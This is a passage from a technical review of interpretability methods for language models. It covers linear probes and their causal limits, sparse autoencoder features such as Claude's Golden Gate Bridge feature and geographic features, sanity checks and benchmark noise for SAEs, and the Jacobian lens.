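Barenholtz ran an even stricter version of this test for places, leaving one continent at a time out of the probe's training data. Every representation, including Llama-2-7B's, then did worse than always predicting the average location. But leaving out the Americas removes nearly all far-western longitudes, so the probe has to predict values unlike any it was trained on. Failing this test therefore does not prove that the model does not represent coordinates.

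### When the model does not use what the probe reads

A probe may pass all of these checks and still detect information that has no effect on the model's output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on versions of a task in which a particular linguistic property made no difference to the right answer. Probes could still recover the property with up to about 80% accuracy, even though the training and test data used different words.

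The way researchers fit a probe can make this worse. As described earlier, Emneby and colleagues found that their most accurate probe for birth years pointed in a direction that had no effect on Llama-2-7B's answers. Their analysis describes activations in terms of directions that are uncorrelated with one another. The weight that a regression probe gives to each direction is then

weight = covariance with the property / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

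where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose direction A has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the property, while direction B has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, A gets a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 10. The probe points almost entirely along B, although B adds only 0.01 to R² if the property has a variance of 1. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points along A.

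Testing on new data sometimes reveals the problem. The unpenalised birth-year probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people left out of the fit, while the penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But in the team's toy model, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate than the penalised one on new data, even though interventions along the unpenalised probe's direction did almost nothing.

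Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by how well interventions work. In Llama-2-7B, the penalised direction they chose this way was within 26 degrees of one they optimised directly for its effect on the output, while the unpenalised direction was 85 degrees away. Even the optimised direction gave only partial control, cutting the error by about half. Their theory covers probes that predict numbers, so it may not apply to yes-or-no probes.

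Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a sharper contrast in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They found 25 cases in which the model accepted a false claim in the prompt, although a readout of its later layers ranked the right answer among the top ten words. A probe trained on 640 prompts about other facts distinguished true claims from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77 at layer 10 of 32. Removing the probe's direction while the model wrote its answer corrected none of the 25 answers, whereas removing the direction associated with the false word corrected 11.

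Davide and Collovà conclude that a model's output need not depend on the information a probe can read from it. Their experiment is a weak test of this for two reasons. They removed the directions only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was about 0.61. And removing a direction that separates true claims from false ones deletes information about truth, so there is no obvious reason to expect the model to become more truthful. Removing the false word's direction has a much more direct effect, because it makes the model less likely to write that word.

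Removing a single direction can also leave the information in place, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates with a model that stores the same quantity twice. If a brick's weight appears in an activation as (5, 5) and the probe reads only the first number, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, 5). The old probe fails, but a newly fitted one can still read the weight, and the model may have been using the second number all along.

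Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On two such tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when Jiang removed one direction. Jiang then removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until the probes fell to chance or the limit of 100 directions was reached. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, the models lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%, which indicates that the models had depended on the information. Fitting a new probe to Minerva's altered activations would be an easy way to check whether the information about truth was gone.

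Conversely, a low probe score does not show that a part of the model is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activations that correspond to objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

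### When the answer hides what the probe reads

Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. They used 80 questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, they fitted probes on questions that agree with common sense, then tested the probes on these 80. The probes identified the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

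The form of the question explains much of this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.8% when it had to choose between two options, one for each direction of cause and effect, but only 26.3% in the same comparison when it was asked a yes-or-no question. Someone who tested only yes-or-no answers would have badly underestimated the model.

Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions this model had answered wrongly and replaced its activation near the end of the network with one from a matching common-sense question. This corrected 57% of the answers. Moving the activation along a single direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

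Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.30 to 0.36 lower, so simple memorisation cannot explain the probe's score. But some of its success may come from recognising how a question was worded, because the right answer partly coincided with the question's format, and directions fitted to one phrasing averaged only 67% on others.

### What probes are still good for

Probes can still be useful. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities that a user's request requires, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified 60% of them correctly in every respect, compared with 39% for a classifier based on word counts. Both did much better on ordinary requests (94% and 83%), so the misleading wording made the probes less accurate too, but their lead over the word-count classifier shows that they used more than individual words.

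How much evidence a probe needs depends on its purpose. A probe that monitors a model can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and continues with a harmless word such as "removed". A probe can detect the toxic quotation although the next word gives no sign of it.

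They then traced which internal features contribute to a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and which contribute to the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 without changing the next word in any prompt. Removing those that contributed only to the next word always changed that word but left the probe's score almost the same. Part of this separation arises because the team left out features that contributed to both. A probe used as a monitor mainly needs to work on new kinds of text.

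To support a claim about what a model represents, a probe should beat static vectors on the same items. It should also keep working on unfamiliar kinds of object, or at least beat a control matched to the most likely shortcut. A claim that the model uses the property also requires an intervention that changes the output in the predicted way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests intervening on features that matter to both the probe and the output. Removing such features changed a model's true-or-false answers much more often than removing equally many that mattered only to the probe.

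A model can use a property it encodes even when static vectors predict that property about as well as its activations do. Barenholtz's article vectors predicted when historical figures died with an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B's activations, so decoding gives no reason to credit the model with more than word associations here. But when Heinzerling and Inui moved the same model's activations along a probe's directions, the years of death in its output changed, which shows that the model was using the stored number, whatever its origin.

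## Sparse features for objects and places

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. Some directions correspond to bridges, cities and drinks.

### More features than dimensions

A Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 numbers, so it has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A model that predicts text has to deal with many more people, places and things than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which is that models get around this limit by using directions that are almost at right angles, of which there are vastly more. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually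 within a degree or two of a right angle.

Because the directions overlap slightly, a feature that is strongly present also shifts the readings for other features. This interference does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once, and features for specific things, such as bridges or coffee, are absent from most sentences.

Superposition would explain why a single number in an activation seldom corresponds to a single property. Researchers separate the features with dictionary learning, which searches for a set of directions such that every activation is close to a sum of a few of them. An SAE is a small neural network that does this approximately, with little enough compute to be practical for a large language model.

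### Decomposing an activation by hand

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here h is the activation, eᵢ and bᵢ are the learned weights and constant for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The feature is active if fᵢ is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant vector c:

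ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these values to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, training could make the penalty negligible by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

Suppose three features had to share activations of only two numbers. In this invented SAE, each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, every direction has length 1, and the constants are zero. The activation is (3, 2).

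| Feature | Direction | Reading | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| fog | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| coffee | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3.4 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (3, 2), so the SAE has rebuilt the activation exactly and describes it as a bridge in fog. Strengths of 6, 6 and 5 would also give (3, 2), but they total 17 instead of 5. With λ at 0.1, the penalty would be 1.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours the simpler description.

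Suppose the text is about drinking coffee on a bridge, and the model adds 3 times the bridge direction to 5 times the coffee direction. The activation is (0, −4). The bridge's reading is 0 and the coffee's is 3.2, so the SAE fails to detect the bridge and underestimates the coffee. With thousands of dimensions, the directions overlap much less, but the same kind of error can occur.

The penalty also makes strengths too low in general, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. Newer SAEs often use a different design, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) adopt for the Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their encoder sets a reading to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and their penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

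### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

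To find features for a particular thing, the team usually gave the model a short prompt and looked at which features were most active. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five in the largest dictionary were:

1. a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. one for the word "bridge" in several languages
3. one for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
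5. one for the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The list suggests that the model represents the bridge separately from the words in its name. To check this, the team measured feature activations on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. The first feature had the highest average activation in every language. These sentences still contain the bridge's name in translation or transliteration, so the result shows only that the feature isn't tied to English spelling.

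The Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to pictures is better evidence. Some features are active on almost any image, so the researchers discarded those that were also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. But Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images, so the result doesn't show that a model can form such a feature from text alone.

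To measure how specific the feature is, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clear match). Where the feature was strongly active, the text almost always referred to the bridge. The feature was also weakly active on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. This could mean that the model uses weak activations for loosely related things, or that the SAE has separated the features imperfectly. It was harder to measure how often text about the bridge fails to activate the feature, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

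Finally, the team fixed the feature's strength at ten times the highest value they had observed. Fixing a strength at s is a form of steering:

h′ = h + (s − f)d

In the invented example, raising the bridge's strength from 3 to 30 changes the activation from (3, 2) to (30, 2), so the bridge far outweighs everything else. The effect on Claude was similarly extreme. Anthropic reported that Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked about it, but after the change it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". For 24 hours, the public could chat with a version that had the feature turned up. According to Anthropic, this version would suggest spending $10 on the bridge's toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

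These answers show that the direction can make the model write about the bridge, which supports the team's interpretation of the feature. They are weaker evidence of what the feature does at its ordinary strength, because the model never produces such extreme activations by itself. They also don't show that the model uses the feature to infer anything about the bridge, such as what it is made of.

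Another of the team's experiments is more informative about ordinary use. The team asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, set each active feature to zero in turn, and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect. So the model relied on the place features when the answer depended on a place. Templeton and colleagues describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked, and some other prompts revealed no such intermediate steps.

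The features that mattered were often not the most active ones. In the question about the capital, the California feature ranked only 97th by activation and the Lakers feature 70th, so a researcher who examined only the most active features would have missed both.

The team also computed difference-of-means directions for several concepts, using only a few examples of each. They could not interpret any of the directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. With so few examples, this is a weak comparison with ordinary probes.

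### Neighbouring features

Templeton and colleagues measured how close two features are by the angle between their directions. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was near features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were farther away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still.

The distances between these features reflect more than geography, although the arrangement looks a little like a map. Anthropic's list of close neighbours also includes the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake, the governor of California and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. The team and the film are not landmarks, but they appear in the same texts as the bridge. Closeness between features is therefore evidence of association, and physical proximity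 is only one source of association.

The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. The smallest SAE had a single feature for San Francisco, which corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower features in the largest. Larger dictionaries also added new subjects. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, while the smallest had nothing similar there.

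### Which things get a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The dictionary is therefore an incomplete record of what the model has stored.

To find out what determines whether a thing gets a feature, the team tested between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model each name and had Claude describe the five most active features. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions referred specifically to that thing.

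Things usually had a feature if they were common enough in the text, and the threshold was similar in all four categories. A thing had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. Fewer features were in use than the dictionary contained, because many were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Never active | In use | Frequency for an even chance |
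|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a thing mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. It is unclear whether the rule depends on frequency in the model's training text or in the SAE's, since the two were very similar. The counts also include some errors, because the metal "lead" is spelled like the verb.

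A model with no feature for a particular thing may still represent it with a combination of other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. A search for a "brick" feature might therefore fail even if the model stores a lot of information about bricks.

### Testing place features on a map

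The examples so far depend on someone reading text and deciding what a feature is about. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) applied a more objective test for places to Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They collected 20,343 names of towns and cities in the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states around New York City. Because many names are ambiguous (Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo), they added the UK country, Italian province or US state to each name.

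They averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each prompt at a middle layer, then trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the averages. To test whether a feature has similar strengths for nearby places, they used a measure of spatial autocorrelation called Moran's I:

I = (n / Σwᵢⱼ) × Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is the feature's strength for place i, x̄ is the average strength, n is the number of places, and the weight wᵢⱼ is larger for places that are close together. Consider four towns along a road, with a weight of 1 for adjacent towns and 0 for all other pairs. If the strengths are 5, 5, 1 and 1, then I is 0.33. If they are 5, 1, 5 and 1, so that every town differs from its neighbours, I is −1. With many places and no spatial pattern, it is close to 0.

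De Sabbata and colleagues counted a feature as spatial if its Moran's I was at least 0.3 and statistically significant. Of the features in the dictionary, 99.53% were never active on any place name, which leaves about 154 that were. Sixty-seven features, more than two fifths of those 154, counted as spatial.

One feature was strong across Wales, but every Welsh prompt contained the word "Wales", which could explain the pattern. Another was strong across all of southern Italy, although the prompts named only provinces. A third was strong for large cities, including New York, London and Milan. A fourth was strong around Venice and Liverpool. De Sabbata and colleagues considered whether the two cities' history as ports could explain this, but Genoa, another major port, did not activate the feature.

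The feature for southern Italy is the most interesting because it groups places in a way that was not given in the prompts. But the model could produce this pattern just by associating the names of southern provinces with one another, as text commonly does. Moran's I cannot distinguish a feature that encodes position from one that responds to a set of regional names. About 15% of the individual numbers in the model's activations, across three layers, passed the same test without any SAE.

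The SAE was also unusual in that only about 154 of its features were ever active, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the activations. It was therefore not really separating features stored in superposition. De Sabbata and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and they did not test whether changing the features changed the model's answers about places.

### Ordinary objects: the thing or its name?

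Researchers can now look for features of ordinary objects in public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope, which cover several families of open models. Many of these dictionaries are much smaller than the ones for Claude. For example, one version of Llama Scope has about 32,000 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If the frequency rule for Claude also holds there, a thing would need to appear about once in 32,000 tokens to have a 50% chance of having its own feature, and coffee might appear that often but a colander probably would not.

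*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined features from this version of Llama Scope. Another language model had labeled each feature based on the text that activates it.

| Label | Layer | Active on | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | 18 | "coffee", "espresso" and their German and Japanese equivalents | the topic of coffee |
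| "references to coffee" | 29 | "coffee shop" and "coffin" | spelling |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | 18 | "Morocco" and other words containing "mor" | spelling |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | 18 | exposure to noise, to new ideas and in photography | one word in all its senses |

The first coffee feature mostly matched its label. It was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee, though it missed some specialised terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema". When Ronge and colleagues increased its strength, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model no longer gave coffee as the ending of a sentence about a Brazilian crop at a Swedish breakfast.

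Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unmodified model used the word "coffin". With the second coffee feature suppressed, it wrote "casket" instead, a different name for the same object. This feature is in layer 29, close to the end of the network, where the model is about to choose a token, so a feature for spelling is unsurprising there. But the Morocco feature is in layer 18, the same layer as the better coffee feature, so the layer alone does not determine what a feature responds to.

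Labels like these can overstate what a feature represents because text that mentions a thing usually also contains its name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had people check the categories GPT-4 had assigned to features of two language models. The checkers moved 11% of the features GPT-4 had classed as being about meaning into other categories. One of the remaining features, classed as "concrete", was active on "the dog ran across the". That phrase alone would fit a feature for dogs, animals or running equally well.

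An experiment can separate a concept from its name by mentioning the name in every prompt and changing only the instruction. In *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, the model copied an unrelated sentence after being told either to think about a concept or not to think about it. SAE features for the concept were stronger when the model was told to think about it, so the name's presence in the prompt cannot fully explain their activation.

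Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a more direct test, a set of informal experiments with drawings made of text. Some were faces built from keyboard characters, and others were written in SVG, a code that describes pictures as circles, curves and other shapes. The researchers deleted all comments and descriptions, so the text never named what the shapes depicted.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the eyes in ASCII and SVG drawings and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. An @ sign activated it only when enough of the drawing came before the sign to suggest a face. A circle in SVG activated it only after a larger circle that could be a head.

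A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had features for the eyes, nose and mouth of a dog drawn in SVG. In a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, features for "bike" and "wheels" were active on the matching parts of the code, and one for a soft or fluffy texture was active on the wings. When the researchers moved the code for the dog's mouth away from the code for its eyes, the mouth feature became most active on the red collar. So the feature responds to what a shape probably depicts, given the code before it, and can be wrong.

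These are the clearest examples of features that respond to an object rather than its name, though they come from a small number of drawings. The model may have learned to connect drawings with names from labelled drawings in its training text. A feature that activates on a wheel drawn in code also does not show that the model represents how wheels move.

Changing some of the features also changed what the model drew. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar picture. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a straight mouth at intermediate strengths and a frown at higher ones, and strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Features like these, which make a particular word more likely, changed the drawing more effectively than features that respond to something already in the text. The feature that best detects an object may therefore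 be the wrong one to change when testing whether the model uses information about that object.

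## How far sparse features can be trusted

Training an SAE produces a dictionary of directions no matter what the activations contain. So a feature labelled "bridge" may be a unit that the model uses, or only a direction that helps the SAE reconstruct activations.

In the invented example of the foggy bridge, the model built the activation (3, 2) from 3 times a bridge direction, (1, 0), and 2 times a fog direction, (0, 1). A dictionary containing (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) would rebuild the same activation exactly, with strengths of 3.6 and 0.2, although the model uses neither direction. These strengths add up to 3.8, compared with 5 for the model's own directions, so the training penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary when a bridge is in fog. For a bridge in clear weather, (3, 0), the strengths add up to 4.2 with the wrong dictionary and 3 with the right one, so the penalty is lower for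 the right one. Which dictionary the SAE learns can therefore depend on how often bridges and fog appear together in its training text.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features, drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions. The team trained four common SAE designs on these activations, each with a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features. For every true feature, they found the dictionary entry with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

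When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (a similarity above 0.8). The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the features.

The team then made some features common and most rare, as in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The rest of those three dictionaries must be duplicates or directions that match no true feature closely. This result suggests that an SAE is more likely to have a sound feature for something mentioned often, such as coffee, than for something mentioned rarely, such as a colander.

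The test is harsh in packing 20 features into 100 numbers, whereas the team's SAEs for a real model used about 160 features for 2,304 numbers, which is roughly a third as crowded. But the artificial features occur independently, which makes the test too easy, because bridges, rivers and tolls tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark in which features come in related groups, and TopK again did best. The other designs explained 77% to 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its best match was only 0.31 to 0.50.

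### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues measured how well an SAE scores on real activations when part of it cannot be learned during training. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three versions restricted in this way.

In the "frozen decoder" version, every feature keeps its random starting direction, and training changes only which text activates the feature. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, a direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above, so it can turn by at most about 37 degrees. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that detect each feature stay random, and training sets only the activation threshold and the direction that the feature adds.

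The team compared the versions in four ways, including the variance explained and whether features have accurate labels. To test the labels, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 randomly chosen features from the text that activated it most. A second copy then used the description to tell 50 activating passages from 50 random ones for each feature. Fully trained features scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. Features in the handicapped SAEs had sensible labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

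For sparse probing, the team picked the feature whose strength differed most between two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a probe on that feature alone. For causal editing, they copied some feature strengths from "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

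| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs on both. But these two baseline scores come from different baselines, and neither did well on everything. In tests of several SAE designs on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

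An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts intact. The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a tie there with the frozen decoder is little evidence about either.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline, but it is less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so one that starts at right angles to the model's bridge direction can turn until its similarity to the bridge direction is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of such a dictionary containing an exact match for an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but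 a strong partial match may be enough for a label or an edit. When they required a similarity of 0.95 with the starting point, which still allows a partial match of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

### What this means for a "bridge" feature

Even with these reservations, an accurate label is weak evidence that the model uses a feature's direction. If the decoder is frozen at random directions, training could still produce a feature that is active on text about bridges and deserves its label. Strengthening that feature would be very unlikely to make the model write about bridges. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature did make the model write about the bridge, so that feature's direction is unlikely to be arbitrary.

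The label test is also easy to pass, because the passages that do not activate the feature are random. A feature for one bridge could pass with the label "San Francisco", since random passages seldom mention the city. The checks on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which used other languages, pictures and text about nearby landmarks, were more demanding. The baseline results are averages over many features, so they cannot show that a particular feature is spurious.

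Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. Someone looking for a "heavy" feature should therefore choose it using one set of objects, test it on another, and run the same search in a partly random dictionary for comparison.

A model with random weights is also a useful control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard analyses identified brain regions that predicted emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, because probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each finding against a specific alternative explanation. For a bridge feature, one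 alternative is that it responds to the spelling of "bridge", like the "coffee" feature that was active on "coffin".

### Noise in the benchmarks

Several of these scores come from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be to count as different. The threshold for sparse probing with one feature was 0.035, so single-run scores of 0.72 and 0.69 could not be reliably told apart. The threshold for the label test was 0.016, which is smaller than the gap between 0.90 and 0.87. These thresholds may differ somewhat for other SAEs.

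Two tests had a more serious fault. One trains a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which all doctors are male, and measures whether removing the features linked to gender removes the bias. The other removes the features that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work. When these tests removed 500 features, scores on both fell as the SAE trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin advises against using either test.

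The remaining tests can distinguish very different SAEs but are poor at distinguishing similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. Rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones. A small improvement on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE has better features for objects, especially because the original probing tasks concern professions, product reviews, languages, computer code and news topics.

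### Known and unknown properties

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. It is based on a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes trained on SAE features do not consistently beat simple probes trained on the activations themselves. This is unsurprising, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activation when it computes its features, while an ordinary probe uses the full activation and is fitted directly to the labels. For a list of objects and their weights, an ordinary probe is therefore the better method to try first.

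Defenders of SAEs reply that the method is valuable because it finds concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe for "fluffy" requires someone to suspect that fluffiness matters and to label examples. The feature for a soft or fluffy texture on the drawn pelican's wings and the one that grouped the provinces of southern Italy required neither. Korznikov and colleagues leave room for this use, since they describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. But partly random dictionaries also produce features with plausible labels, so a feature found this way is best treated as a hypothesis to test with a probe on new examples and an intervention.

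### The Jacobian lens

Several methods from 2026 do without a dictionary of this kind. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The method starts from a question about cause and effect: if the activation at one token changes slightly, how do the model's final activations change, at that token and at all later ones? A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, contains the answer for one prompt. The researchers average it over tokens and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for each layer, and then compute

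scores = W · norm(J·h)

where h is the activation, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns final activations into scores for tokens. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the activation disposes the model to write, now or later. Each direction thus comes with a name, and nobody has to guess a label from examples.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer became "6". On 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

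The spider direction might have worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8". To check, the team also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then its number of legs.

In another experiment, the same swap from France to China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Similarly, a model might represent a brick's weight once and use it to answer questions about both a balance and a paper bag. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries succeeded most often, and swaps between numbers least often.

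The lens also helps explain why a probe can read information that has little effect. For each unspoken step, the team computed a difference-of-means direction and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the team prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

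The method misses a good deal. Its directions stand for single tokens, so an object whose name spans several tokens has no direction. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the network. In addition, the model can use information without going through the lens directions. Researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model might likewise use an object's weight to predict ordinary text without the lens showing it.

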